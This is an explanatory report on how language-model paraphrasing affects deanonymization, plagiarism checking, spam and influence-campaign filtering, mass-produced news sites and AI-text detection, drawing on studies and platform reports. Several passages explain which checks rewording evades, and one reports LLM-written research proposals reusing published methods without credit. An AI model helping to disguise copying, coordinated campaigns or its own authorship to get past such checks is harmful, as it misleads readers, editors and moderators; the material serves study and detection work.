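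Another test ran in the opposite direction. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system had to find each person's forum account among about 89,000. It worked as follows:

1. A model summarized what each account's posts revealed about the owner's life and career.
2. Software turned the summaries into vectors and picked the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none.
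4. A stronger model checked the choice and stated how confident it was, and the system gave an answer only above a chosen level of confidence.

When that level was set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compares a fixed list of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

People who wrote more were easier to find in a test on Reddit users. Lermen and colleagues tried to match each person's comments about films in one forum with the same person's comments in others. When only one film came up in both places, their system found 3.1% of the users, with 90% of its answers right. With ten or more films in common, it found 48.1%.

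Writing style played a small part in these tests. Lermen and colleagues list it among the features that a model can extract from posts, alongside interests, demographics and accidental disclosures, but they describe content as the "primary signal". The LinkedIn test relied on biography, and the film test on which films people discussed and what they thought of them. The researchers did not measure how much style contributed or try the system on paraphrased accounts. Still, a summary discards most of the original wording before any comparison, so faithfully paraphrasing every post should leave the summary almost unchanged.

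The success rates probably overstate the risk for people who take care to stay anonymous, because someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile has little reason to be discreet in the forum. Alice could also be more discreet by leaving out the meeting, but then a journalist would have one less incident to check.

### The same rewording by three people

Suppose three people each have a model remove their writing habits from a draft. Alice has written her letter. A man banned from selling investments has written a newsletter, which he will sign as an invented adviser. Another man has written anonymous threats to his former wife. All three texts would look much the same to a stylometrist, with the writer's habits replaced by a model's.

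Alice's letter, like the nurse's report on her hospital, is openly anonymous and is not a misuse. But if she signed it "forty members of staff", the same rewording would help her mislead readers, who could fairly assume that forty people agreed.

The investment newsletter is a clear case of misuse. Its readers believe the adviser has a clean record and may hand over their savings because of this, and the rewording makes a former customer less likely to recognize the author.

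The threats fit the definition less neatly. Like Alice's letter, they are openly anonymous, so the man isn't necessarily deceiving his former wife about who sent them. But she and the police are entitled to find out who is threatening her, and the rewording makes that harder. They are entitled to know because of the threats themselves, which would be just as wrong if he had written them in his own style.

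A woman who has left an abusive husband may also need a language model to paraphrase what she writes. Lermen and colleagues list abuse survivors, activists and whistleblowers among the people deanonymization could harm. If she posts in a support group under a made-up name, a paraphrase may keep him from recognizing her phrasing, but he could still recognize the town, the children's ages and the month she left.

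## Hiding what a text was copied from

Plagiarism means presenting somebody else's words, structure or ideas as one's own. A paraphraser replaces the words but usually keeps the structure and ideas. A student who has a model reword a copied article has therefore still plagiarized, although the copying will be harder to detect with software.

### Plagiarism, copyright and undisclosed AI use

Copyright infringement is the legal wrong of copying protected expression without the owner's permission or a legal exception such as fair use. Giving credit does not excuse it, so a website that posts the whole of a new novel without permission infringes even if it names the author and so avoids plagiarism. A student who hands in a chapter of Dickens as her own plagiarizes but does not infringe, because the copyright has expired. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a thorough paraphrase is often legally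 safer than a copy. But a court may still find that the paraphrase took too much of the original's selection and arrangement, which is a risk for websites that reword news in bulk.

Undisclosed use of AI breaks a rule about help, and it can happen without plagiarism. If a student has a model write an essay from scratch and doesn't disclose it, there may be no author she should have credited. A student can also commit both offences at once, and admitting one doesn't excuse the other. She may truthfully write "I used AI to improve the language" at the end of an essay even though she took its argument from somebody else's article without credit.

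Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a student copies a passage from the Harlow Bridge newsletter, changes a few words in each sentence, and cites the newsletter at the end. Her teacher will know where the facts came from but will think the phrasing is hers. Teachers call this patchwriting, and universities differ on whether to punish it or teach the student to do better. If a model rewords the whole passage, the newsletter's phrasing is gone, but the new phrasing isn't the student's either.

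Suppose the newsletter's writer had gone through the council's accounts and argued that the rent was too high for any private operator. A student who repeats this argument in new words, without credit, has plagiarized an idea. The student could repeat the date the pool closed without credit, because that fact belongs to no one. Somebody else could arrive at the same argument independently from the accounts, so proving plagiarism would require evidence that the student had seen the newsletter.

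A researcher who rewords her own published paper and sends it to a second journal misleads the editor, who thinks the work is new. This isn't plagiarism by the definition above, because she takes nothing from anyone else, though people often call it self-plagiarism. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, treats it separately as redundant publication.

### How text matching works and what it misses

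A typical plagiarism checker first strips out formatting, and often punctuation and capitals, so that trivial changes have no effect. It then looks up a selection of the document's short strings in its index of stored texts, joins neighbouring matches into passages, and reports what percentage of the text they cover, in total and for each source. A person then reads the passages and decides whether they are quotation, coincidence or copying.

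One changed word breaks every string that contains it. If software replaces a share *p* of the words at random, a five-word string survives only if all five words do, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)⁵. The reported percentage falls more slowly, because a word still counts as matched if any string containing it survives. The expected share of matched words is

> (1 − *p*)⁵ × (1 + 4*p*)

Replacing 12.6% of the words should therefore leave about 77% of the text matched, and replacing 19.4% should leave about 60%.

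Those two rates come from an experiment that Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, a doctoral thesis, reprints. Wahle and four co-authors assembled 160 documents from paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, research preprints and student theses. They left a quarter of the documents unchanged and put the rest through two commercial programs that swap words for synonyms, one of them at two strengths. Turnitin then reported these average percentages of matching text:

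| Source of the paragraphs | Unchanged | Program A, lighter | Program A, heavier | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 98.7 | 74.5 | 50.1 | 30.2 |
| Research preprints | 84.0 | 58.5 | 38.8 | 7.0 |
| Student theses | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

On the Wikipedia paragraphs, program A's lighter rewording cut the matched share to 75% of its original level, and its heavier rewording cut it to 51%. The formula is close for the lighter version but too optimistic for the heavier one. PlagScan, another checker, matched 65% of the unchanged Wikipedia text and at most 19% of any reworded version.

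Turnitin matched only 5% of the text copied word for word from student theses, apparently because few of the theses were in its collection. A student who copies from an unpublished thesis may not need to reword anything. But the checkers usually identified the correct source even when they matched a low percentage of the text, and a teacher who opens that source can see the rest of the copying.

A full paraphrase by a language model may leave even less. In the Harlow Bridge paraphrase, only the pool and the date still matched, and lowering the checker's threshold enough to flag it would also flag every other account of the closure.

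### Odd phrases left by synonym software

Synonym programs leave a different kind of evidence, because they replace the words of fixed technical terms one at a time and produce terms that no specialist would use. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov named these expressions in the title of their 2021 paper, *Tortured phrases*. One of their examples is "work process motor", for "workflow engine". They came across the first phrases by chance and found more in the papers that contained them. By May 25, 2021 they had 30 phrases, which they used to search the full text of papers in Dimensions, an academic search engine.

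Cabanac and others later built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches the scientific literature for such phrases and leaves a person to check each paper it finds. The check is necessary because some papers only quote the phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (a 2025 essay on doubtful papers in data visualization) quotes so many that its author expected the screener to pick it up. ("Arbitrary timberland" is a random forest, a common statistical method.)

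Finding new phrases automatically is harder. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024), which uses a language model to look for unlikely wording, found 87% of the tortured phrases in its test. But only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured, so experts would have to remove the rest.

Publishers are still retracting these papers. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, reports in *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) that IOP Publishing has retracted nearly 100 papers from three of its conference series. One of them had "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of "smart grids" and "smart homes". The site notes that such phrases are older than AI tools. A language model normally keeps "smart grid" because the term is common in its training data. The phrases are therefore strong evidence that a paper was copied, but a newer paper without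 them may be just as heavily copied.

### Recognizing a paraphrase without its source

Readers can notice clumsy substitutions even when they have never seen the original. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people read single paragraphs and judged whether a machine had paraphrased them. They were right 82% of the time about paragraphs from a program that substitutes synonyms, and 53% of the time about paragraphs from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Guessing would have given 50%.

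Another group rated the paragraphs for quality on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-3's paraphrases got 3.92 for clarity, almost the same as the originals' 3.98, while the synonym program got 2.52. For fluency, GPT-3's paraphrases got 3.60 and the originals 4.21, although GPT-3's score is given as 4.2 in the paper's abstract. PlagScan did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's paraphrases from original text, but Wahle and colleagues counted a paragraph as caught only if more than half of it matched a source.

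The researchers picked paraphrases that shared little wording with the originals, which may have made the test harder than everyday cases. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so people would probably do no better today. Participants judged whether a machine had reworded the text, which is not an offence in itself. Someone who answers correctly still doesn't know whether there was a source to credit, or what it was.

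Software can learn to recognize one program's rewording almost perfectly. In the experiment with the synonym programs, Wahle and his co-authors trained eight neural networks on Wikipedia paragraphs that program B had reworded. All eight scored above 99 out of 100 on new Wikipedia paragraphs from the same program. They scored between 37 and 63 on program A's lighter rewording, which was not in their training data. People averaged 78% on program B and 66% on program A. The networks generally recognized program A's heavier rewording more easily, although it left Turnitin with less text to match.

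The abstract of Wahle's thesis makes a larger claim, that language models trained on types of paraphrase, such as changes in word order or synonym swaps, beat people at detecting plagiarism, by 89.6% to 78.4% on Wikipedia cases and by 66.5% to 55.7% on research papers. These figures appear to come from other tests. In the thesis's full text, 89.55 is the score of a simple classifier trained on program B's output, and 66.52 is GPT-3's score at recognizing its own paraphrases after seeing a few examples. Neither system was trained on paraphrase types. The thesis does report that such training improved performance on related tasks, including spotting duplicate questions on Quora, so it may well help detect plagiarism too, but the two comparisons don't show that it does.

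### Comparing meaning, citations and structure

To find the source of a full paraphrase, software has to compare something the paraphraser didn't change, such as meaning. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, as in the authorship methods, but developers train this one to give similar vectors to passages with similar content, whatever their style. The software then looks for the stored passages whose vectors are closest to that of the suspicious passage. The two Harlow Bridge versions would almost certainly have similar vectors.

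A regional newspaper's report on the closure would also match the newsletter closely in meaning, even if the journalist had never seen it. Two people describing the same event say many of the same things, so a close match in meaning is much more likely to be an accident than an exact match of forty words. The problem grows with the size of the collection being searched. If a program wrongly matches only one unrelated passage in 100,000, it will return about 100 false matches for every passage it checks against a collection of ten million. A stricter threshold would cut the false matches but miss more of the looser paraphrases.

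Software can also detect copying in academic writing by comparing citations. It lists the works that each paper cites, in order, and looks for pairs of papers that share long sequences. Rewording and translation rarely change these sequences, because names and dates stay the same. Eight works can appear in 40,320 orders, so two papers that cite the same eight in the same order look suspicious, though two independent introductions to a small field may both go through the standard works from oldest to newest. The method also fails on essays with few references and on a copied paragraph that contains none.

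A program or a person can also reduce each text to an outline and compare the order of the claims, because a copied argument tends to keep its steps. False matches are common here too, because many kinds of writing follow a template. Medical papers usually go from background to methods to results, and two lab reports on the same experiment should have nearly the same outline. A shared sequence counts as evidence when the subject didn't require it, such as the same unusual example followed by the same digression.

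### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

Language models can also reproduce somebody's idea in new words without being asked to. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to read 50 research documents written by language models and search for existing work that resembled them, as someone investigating plagiarism would. Earlier studies had asked experts only how novel such ideas seemed.

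The experts found that 24% of the documents had taken all or much of their method from existing papers without credit, and the papers' authors confirmed this. Including cases the researchers could not verify, the share was 36%. In one case study, the proposed method matched a published one part by part but used different terms. Turnitin detected none of the borrowing.

A model given the source paper recognized the borrowing about 89% of the time. Finding the right paper among millions is therefore harder than comparing two documents. Human experts search partly from memory, which limits them to papers they have read.

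Fifty documents is a small sample, and 24% would be easier to interpret next to the rate among proposals by human researchers. Experts told to look for copying may also see it more readily. Still, a researcher who signs a document containing a copied idea presents the idea as her own, even if she doesn't know where it came from. This misleads readers as much as if she had hidden the source deliberately. A university would probably treat it as carelessness if she hadn't searched the literature, and as bad luck if she had searched thoroughly.

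### Copycat papers

Medical journals have a related problem with papers that repeat one another's studies. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, examined papers that used NHANES, a large American survey of health and nutrition whose data anyone can download. They counted papers as redundant if the papers tested whether the same factor was associated with the same condition in the same national population. They found 411 such papers published between January 2021 and July 2025, in 112 journals. Six papers in one year reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and the oxidative balance score, a rating of diet and lifestyle.

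There were 12 redundant papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, about 17 times as many, while the number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but the researchers matched papers by topic, so the count doesn't show that anyone copied or reworded a text. Two teams can have the same idea, and the first paper in each group didn't repeat an earlier one. In an earlier study of NHANES papers, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) also warned against treating individual papers as the products of paper mills.

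To test whether copying could escape notice, Maupin and colleagues used language models to turn published papers into three new ones with altered results. They checked the new papers with iThenticate, which many publishers use. The overall similarity scores, excluding reference lists, were 26%, 19% and 14%. No single source accounted for more than 5%, and according to guidance from the publisher Springer Nature, scores of 1% to 5% for one source generally show no sign of plagiarism. None of the papers contained tortured phrases. Each paper took about two hours to produce, much of it spent correcting the models' mistakes.

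Three papers are enough to show that this is possible but too few to show how often it works, and the researchers didn't test whether an editor or reviewer would have accepted the papers. They also argue that COPE's category of redundant publication is too narrow, because it covers authors who submit the same work to several journals. A paper mill can sell versions of one study to several customers, who then publish them under different authors' names.

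Repetition does harm even when every paper is honest. According to Maupin and colleagues, one careful analysis of NHANES found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after accounting for diet and access to food. Three simpler papers reported the link, so a reader who counts papers would reach the wrong conclusion. Those three had 30 citations in total, while the careful paper had two.

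A follow-up paper, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), looked at 36 health data sources and found suspicious growth in papers using nine of them. The number of these papers rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the earlier trend predicted. Their titles also became more alike. Among papers on one American database of deaths and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. These figures measure formulaic publishing, and some of the extra papers may be original.

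### What a careful reader can still catch

Mistakes are often better evidence of copying than correct facts. Suppose the repairs to the Harlow Bridge pool would cost £401,000, but the newsletter swapped two digits and printed £410,000. A model asked only to reword the newsletter will repeat the wrong figure. The correct figure could have come from any accurate source, but if only one independent account in 200 would make the same mistake, the shared error gives a likelihood ratio of about 200 in favour of copying. This assumes the mistake wasn't in the council's own press release, since both writers might then have got it from there.

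Data can also reveal copying, since two surveys of different people should not produce averages that are identical to the second decimal place. A forger can change the numbers, as Maupin and colleagues did, but invented results may not agree with each other. Because NHANES is public, anyone with some statistical training can also repeat the analysis and check the published figures. This takes hours, which is why few reviewers do it. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) suggests practical ways for publishers, reviewers and readers to recognize formulaic papers sooner.

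Reference lists are quicker to check. When iThenticate included them, the scores of the two rewritten papers that had kept their old references rose from 26% to 37% and from 14% to 25%. The third paper had new references, and its score rose by only two points. Editors often exclude reference lists because papers on the same topic often cite the same works even when nobody has copied, so a high score from the references is only a reason to look more closely. A wrong page number that appears in both lists is stronger evidence, because it suggests that one author copied the entry without opening the cited paper.

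Copied structure takes the longest to detect, since the reader needs both texts and has to know the subject well enough to see which choices the writer could have made differently. Finding the second text also depends largely on chance. In June 2026 a student asked Jane Medwell, an education researcher, whether she knew that somebody had republished her 2007 paper on handwriting. Retraction Watch's *‘Shameless cheating’* (2026) reports that a nearly identical version had appeared under another name in a different journal in 2019, and that the journal removed it only after Retraction Watch made enquiries. The copier had barely reworded the paper, so the journal would almost certainly have found the copying if it had run a text matcher that held the 2007 original.

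## Spam and coordinated posts that no longer match

Unlike a plagiarism checker, a spam filter doesn't need a stored original, because it compares messages with each other. But a spammer can now word each of 10,000 messages differently for a few hundred dollars at most, and a filter that compares only wording may treat them as unrelated.

### Volume and consent

Spam is any message sent in bulk to people who haven't agreed to receive it. Spamhaus, whose lists of spam senders many mail providers use to block email, says "it's not about content, it's about consent". It doesn't matter who or what wrote the message. A letter that a salesman types himself is spam if he emails it to 50,000 strangers, but a newsletter written by a model isn't spam if it goes only to willing subscribers.

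Rewording doesn't stop a mailing from being bulk. For messages to count as bulk, Spamhaus's *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003) requires them to have "substantively identical content", and 10,000 wordings of one offer are the same in substance.

Personalised marketing is harder to classify. Suppose a garden centre emails 10,000 customers who ticked a box asking for offers, and a model words each email differently and mentions what the customer last bought. These bulk emails aren't spam, because the customers agreed to receive them. They would be spam if the garden centre bought a list of addresses and sent its offers to strangers. American law may still allow this, because the CAN-SPAM Act lets businesses send unsolicited advertising under certain conditions, such as offering a way to opt out.

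Some definitions of spam work badly when each message is personalized. Vanilla's *Unwanted or unsolicited e-mail messages* repeats a common one, which also requires that the message would suit many other people equally well. An email about the rose bush that one woman bought in April suits only her, so a spammer could avoid the label by adding a personal detail to each message. A better test is whether one sender made much the same offer to thousands of people.

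People come across search spam, fake reviews and coordinated posts while browsing rather than in their inboxes, so consent works differently. Search spam consists of pages published in large numbers to attract visitors from search engines, with little concern for whether the pages help them. A fake review comes from someone who was never a customer. Coordinated posts come from accounts that look like separate people but secretly have one organizer. People who open a review site have agreed to read what customers think, but not several reviews by the owner posing as different customers.

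Openly organized campaigns are different because each message comes from a real person who agrees with it, as when a charity asks its supporters to send a prepared letter to their member of parliament. If a model rewords every copy, the politician may overestimate how much effort each supporter made but will still count the supporters correctly.

### How a filter groups messages

A filter that looks for bulk messages can break each message into short strings of words, as a plagiarism checker does. It then measures how similar two messages are by dividing the number of strings found in both by the number found in either. It joins similar pairs into groups and treats a group as a campaign once it has enough messages. Since 10,000 messages form almost 50 million pairs, filters usually compare fingerprints instead of full texts.

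Here are four invented reviews of a restaurant, each 20 words long:

- the owner's fake review: "We came here for my mother's birthday and the lamb was the best we have ever eaten. Book early, though."
- the same review with one word changed: "We came here for my father's birthday and the lamb was the best we have ever eaten. Book early, though."
- a model's paraphrase: "Celebrated my mum's birthday at this place. No lamb we had tasted before comes close, but reserve a table early."
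- a real customer's review: "Took my daughter for her birthday. The lamb was excellent and the staff were lovely, so we will be back."

| Compared with the owner's fake review | Three-word strings in common | Single words in common |
|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 15 of 21 (0.71) | 17 of 19 (0.89) |
| Model's paraphrase | 0 of 36 (0) | 5 of 33 (0.15) |
| Real customer's review | 1 of 35 (0.03) | 8 of 29 (0.28) |

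A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would catch the owner if he changed only one word, but not if he used the paraphrase. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't help. By either measure, the real customer's review is closer to the fake than the paraphrase is, so the filter would flag the customer's review first.

### Email written with models

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study of how often attackers use language models, which the email security company carried out with Wei Hao and other researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can be sure who wrote a given spam email, so they assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any of those early emails that a detector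 flagged as a false alarm, and used the false alarms to judge how reliable the detector was on later emails.

They estimated that by April 2025 models had generated 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. These are shares of emails, so a few senders with very large mailings could account for much of the 51%. The estimates also come from email that the company had already recognized as unwanted, so the share among messages that got through could be higher if rewording helps spam get past filters.

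The model-written emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they didn't convey more urgency. The researchers concluded that attackers were mostly polishing their emails and hadn't changed their tactics. They also found emails that looked like reworded variants of each other. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends two versions and keeps the one that gets more clicks. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* quotes Hao as saying that attackers mainly want to evade filters and correct mistakes. The variants are consistent with either testing or filter evasion, and only the sender's records would show whether anyone compared the results.

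A model can also change what each message is about. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this with phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The researchers searched the web for information about each of 7,700 participants and had a model tailor emails to them. These got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails, whether people or models had written the generic ones. The personal details therefore seem to have mattered more than the fluent prose. They also make the emails harder to group as one campaign, because the emails no longer share a topic.

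### Copied and reworded slogans

Political campaigns often have many accounts post the same slogan word for word, which internet users call copypasta. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording makes such campaigns more effective in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They used Twitter posts from the #StopTheSteal campaign about the 2020 American election and the #Plandemic campaign, which claimed that a powerful elite was exploiting the COVID-19 virus for profit.

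To find the copied posts, they turned each post into a vector and linked any two whose cosine similarity was at least 0.9. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. This picked out 14,213 of 342,054 #StopTheSteal posts. They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase copied posts from both campaigns, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied and reduced similarity in meaning by about 7%.

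Dash and colleagues warn that platforms' copy filters may miss paraphrased posts. That probably depends on whether a filter compares words or meaning. If identical posts score 1, a 7% drop in similarity leaves the average paraphrase at about 0.93, which is still above their cut-off, though they didn't test this. But a filter that compares meaning will also group posts from genuine supporters who make the same point in their own words.

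The paraphrases can also resemble each other. Dash and colleagues print three versions of one false post about vaccines, and all three contain the phrase "blood clots, strokes, heart attacks, blindness, and", which isn't in the original. A filter that compared the versions with each other would find this seven-word match. Three examples from an old model don't show how common such matches are.

In 2024 the researchers recruited 1,200 American adults and assigned 401 to see paraphrased slogans, 405 to see copied ones, and the rest to see control posts. Each participant saw posts on both topics, and in the two campaign groups seven out of every ten posts repeated the message. Participants who saw the paraphrases gave higher estimates than the control group of how many people agreed with the campaign's broad false claim. The difference was 1.7 points on the researchers' scale, with an uncertainty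 range of 0.2 to 3.2. Copied slogans raised the estimate by 1.2 points, which could have been chance.

That doesn't show that paraphrasing works better than copying. The two methods differed by only half a point, well within chance, and getting a clear result for one but not the other is weak evidence of a difference. Neither method made participants as a whole significantly more likely to believe the claims. After participants read the paraphrases, belief in the exact claim rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

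Copied slogans made people less willing to share the posts, whereas paraphrased ones had no clear effect. Participants recognized that both kinds of post were meant to persuade. On a scale of 1 to 6, they rated that intent at 5.14 for copied slogans and 5.20 for paraphrased ones, perhaps because seven posts in ten made the same point. A real campaign's posts would probably appear over weeks and make up a smaller share of what people see, and their effect could be larger or smaller.

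AI-text detectors were little help. Dash and colleagues ran five of them on the #StopTheSteal posts, and the most accurate caught 30% of the paraphrases while wrongly flagging 3% of the copied posts. Another caught 62% but wrongly flagged half of the copied posts. These detectors are now old, and short posts contain little text for any detector to analyze. Even a perfect detector would show only that a model had worded the posts, not that one organizer was behind them.

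### What rewording leaves unchanged

The people behind most campaigns want something from the reader, and this leaves evidence outside the wording. Ten thousand differently worded advertisements may all lead to one shop, and scam victims who compare bank statements may find they all paid the same account. Similarly, the security firm Cofense found that phishing emails with different texts, links and attachments often depend on the same infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*.

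A receiving email server also records the network address of the machine that delivered each message, so a mail provider can count how much arrives from that address and how many people report it as spam. Blocklists also use spamtraps, which are addresses that nobody has ever given out. Word to the Wise's *Define "spam"* (2010) explains that blocklist operators assume someone who emails one person without permission is probably emailing many others. Paraphrasing the message doesn't weaken that inference, because it depends on the address on the envelope.

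On social media, the best evidence is often an account's history. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of X accounts that posted variations of a false claim that ChatGPT had exposed their data. OpenAI's models don't appear to have written these posts. Investigators linked the accounts to another operation that had used ChatGPT to criticize American tariffs, because accounts from both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. X appears to have suspended them all without OpenAI's help.

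OpenAI was the target of this campaign, so it isn't a neutral judge, but X's suspensions suggest that X also found the accounts suspicious. The operators of a second group of ChatGPT accounts in the same report evidently knew about this kind of evidence. They wrote work reports about making their accounts look credible and avoiding suspension, and doing those things takes far more effort than rewording a comment. Most of the posts that OpenAI found from the two operations got little or no response.

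A single shared trait may have an innocent explanation. A restaurant that appears on television can get twenty honest reviews in one evening, and thousands of honest businesses send newsletters through the same mail service. Several shared traits together are stronger evidence. Suppose the odds that one person runs two accounts start at 1 to 1,000. If posting within the same hour is 10 times as likely when one person runs both, and opening both accounts on the same day is 50 times as likely, the odds rise to 500 to 1,000, a probability of one in three. If the accounts also share a payment card, and that is 100 times as likely when one person runs both, the probability rises to 98%. Multiplying these ratios is valid only if the traits are independent, and two customers who joined on the same day to use the same voucher might well post in the same hour.

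Platforms, mail providers and banks hold most of this evidence. Readers usually see only the wording and an account's public page, and researchers see less than they used to. Dash and colleagues note that X's changes to data access have made their method of collecting posts too expensive. Rewording therefore protects a campaign better against outsiders than against the platform it uses.

### Copied text in influence operations

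Covert campaigns sometimes copy text without rewording it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the website of the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign in the English that they were Russian. But OpenAI checked 36 articles that the website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some were under the wrong name, including an article on migration credited to an Australian professor of food science.

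A text matcher could have found those copies. Other pages on the site seem to be machine translations of drafts by a Slavic speaker. One mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname. The operators had a model disguise their social media posts but left an obvious clue on the website those posts advertised. Few people saw the posts, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

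### Websites that reword the news

Rewording is part of the business for websites that depend on other outlets' reporting. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began to notice such sites in 2024, when Google alerts sent him to news sites whose journalists didn't exist. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), he explains that the articles were either French translations of stories from outlets such as Politico, or AI paraphrases of real journalists' work that avoided accusations of "duplicate content". The sites give those journalists no credit and compete with them for readers.

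Manach had identified about 75 sites by May 2024, according to The Media Online. The count had passed 4,000 by July 2025, as Waugh (2025) reported in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, and 15,000 in French alone a year later. These figures don't measure how fast paraphrasing has spread, because one journalist's count depends on how hard he looks and some of the sites invent stories instead of rewording them. The owners earn advertising money when Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, shows their pages, or they sell links that make other websites look more popular to search engines.

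Other companies buy real publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that Brown Brothers Media bought sites known for subjects such as space travel and parenting, then filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. They also accuse the company of plagiarism and of using fake writers. In 2025 it claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its sites, which is hard for outsiders to check. It began deleting large amounts of material when the reporters asked questions, and within two weeks of the article it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026).

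Readers who trusted one of these publications before the sale had no reason to suspect a change, because its name and address stayed the same. Most readers go by those when deciding whether to believe a news story.

### Google's policy on mass-produced pages

Google can reduce these sites' income by showing them to fewer people. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* found AI rewrites of other outlets' stories in Google News, and Google replied that it didn't focus on whether a person or an AI had written an article. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) later announced a rule against "scaled content abuse", generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users. The rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages.

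The current version, on Google's spam policies page, covers copied material that is disguised with automatic synonyms or translation and offers users little. Paraphrasing with a language model clearly falls under it too. It also covers running several sites to hide the scale of the operation. Google enforces its policies with automated systems and human reviewers, and a site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results.

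The rule applies whatever the method, so Google doesn't have to prove that a model reworded the text. But it has to judge purpose and usefulness, which is hard to do from a single page. Suppose a volunteer uses a model to translate the Harlow Bridge newsletter for the town's Polish residents, with a credit and a link. That helps people who couldn't otherwise read it. A company could run the same software on 5,000 local newsletters to sell advertising, and its page about the swimming pool might match the volunteer's word for word. Google would have to look at the company's other pages for signs of what it was doing.

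Google reported in *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. Google made this measurement itself, in the first weeks after the rule took effect. Manach's count rose from 4,000 to 15,000 long after that, but the two figures are compatible because a site can exist without appearing in search results. The rise suggests that enough of the sites still made money for their owners to keep building more.

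Penalizing one site does little harm to an owner who has dozens. But according to Jordaan, fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, through networks of sites that link to each other, so each operator would average more than 25 sites. Paraphrasing the articles doesn't hide these links, so Google could use them to find the rest of a network once it had caught one member. It would then need to check that it wasn't penalizing honest sites that had only bought a link.

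## Hiding that a machine wrote the text

Google's rule against mass-produced pages applies whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a website owner can't get around it by making a model's articles look human. Hiding the model's role does help a student whose university bans AI-written essays, or a freelancer whose client pays for human work. Such people often have a model reword the text. A machine has still chosen the words, so this works only if the new wording lacks the features that a detector measures, and detectors measure several different things.

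### Predictability scores

The simplest detectors run a text through a reference model, which assigns each word a probability given the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

> perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log P over all T words)

P is the probability of a word, and T is the number of words. Suppose the words of a four-word sentence have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The sentence is as surprising as if the writer had chosen each word from four equally likely ones. If a paraphraser swaps the last word for one with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 8.

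Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared people's and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. When perplexity was measured with GPT-2, a small, old model, the median was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. Ranking the answers by perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.91.

Human text can also be predictable, for instance because it covers a familiar subject in the usual way. DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, allows for this by making small changes to a text and checking whether they lower its probability. Nearly any change tends to lower the probability of text straight from a model, while changes to human text may raise or lower it.

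These scores can also be backwards. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39 for two perplexity-based detectors on "AI-styled" rewrites by models from 2026, which means the detectors usually scored a rewrite as more human than a text by a person. Reversing the scores would give 0.63 and 0.61, but the reversed detectors would then misclassify the plain ChatGPT answers that Baidya and colleagues tested as human.

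### Trained classifiers

Other detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples. Chatbots tend to give longer answers than people do, so a network can score well by learning length alone. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer of similar length before training five such networks.

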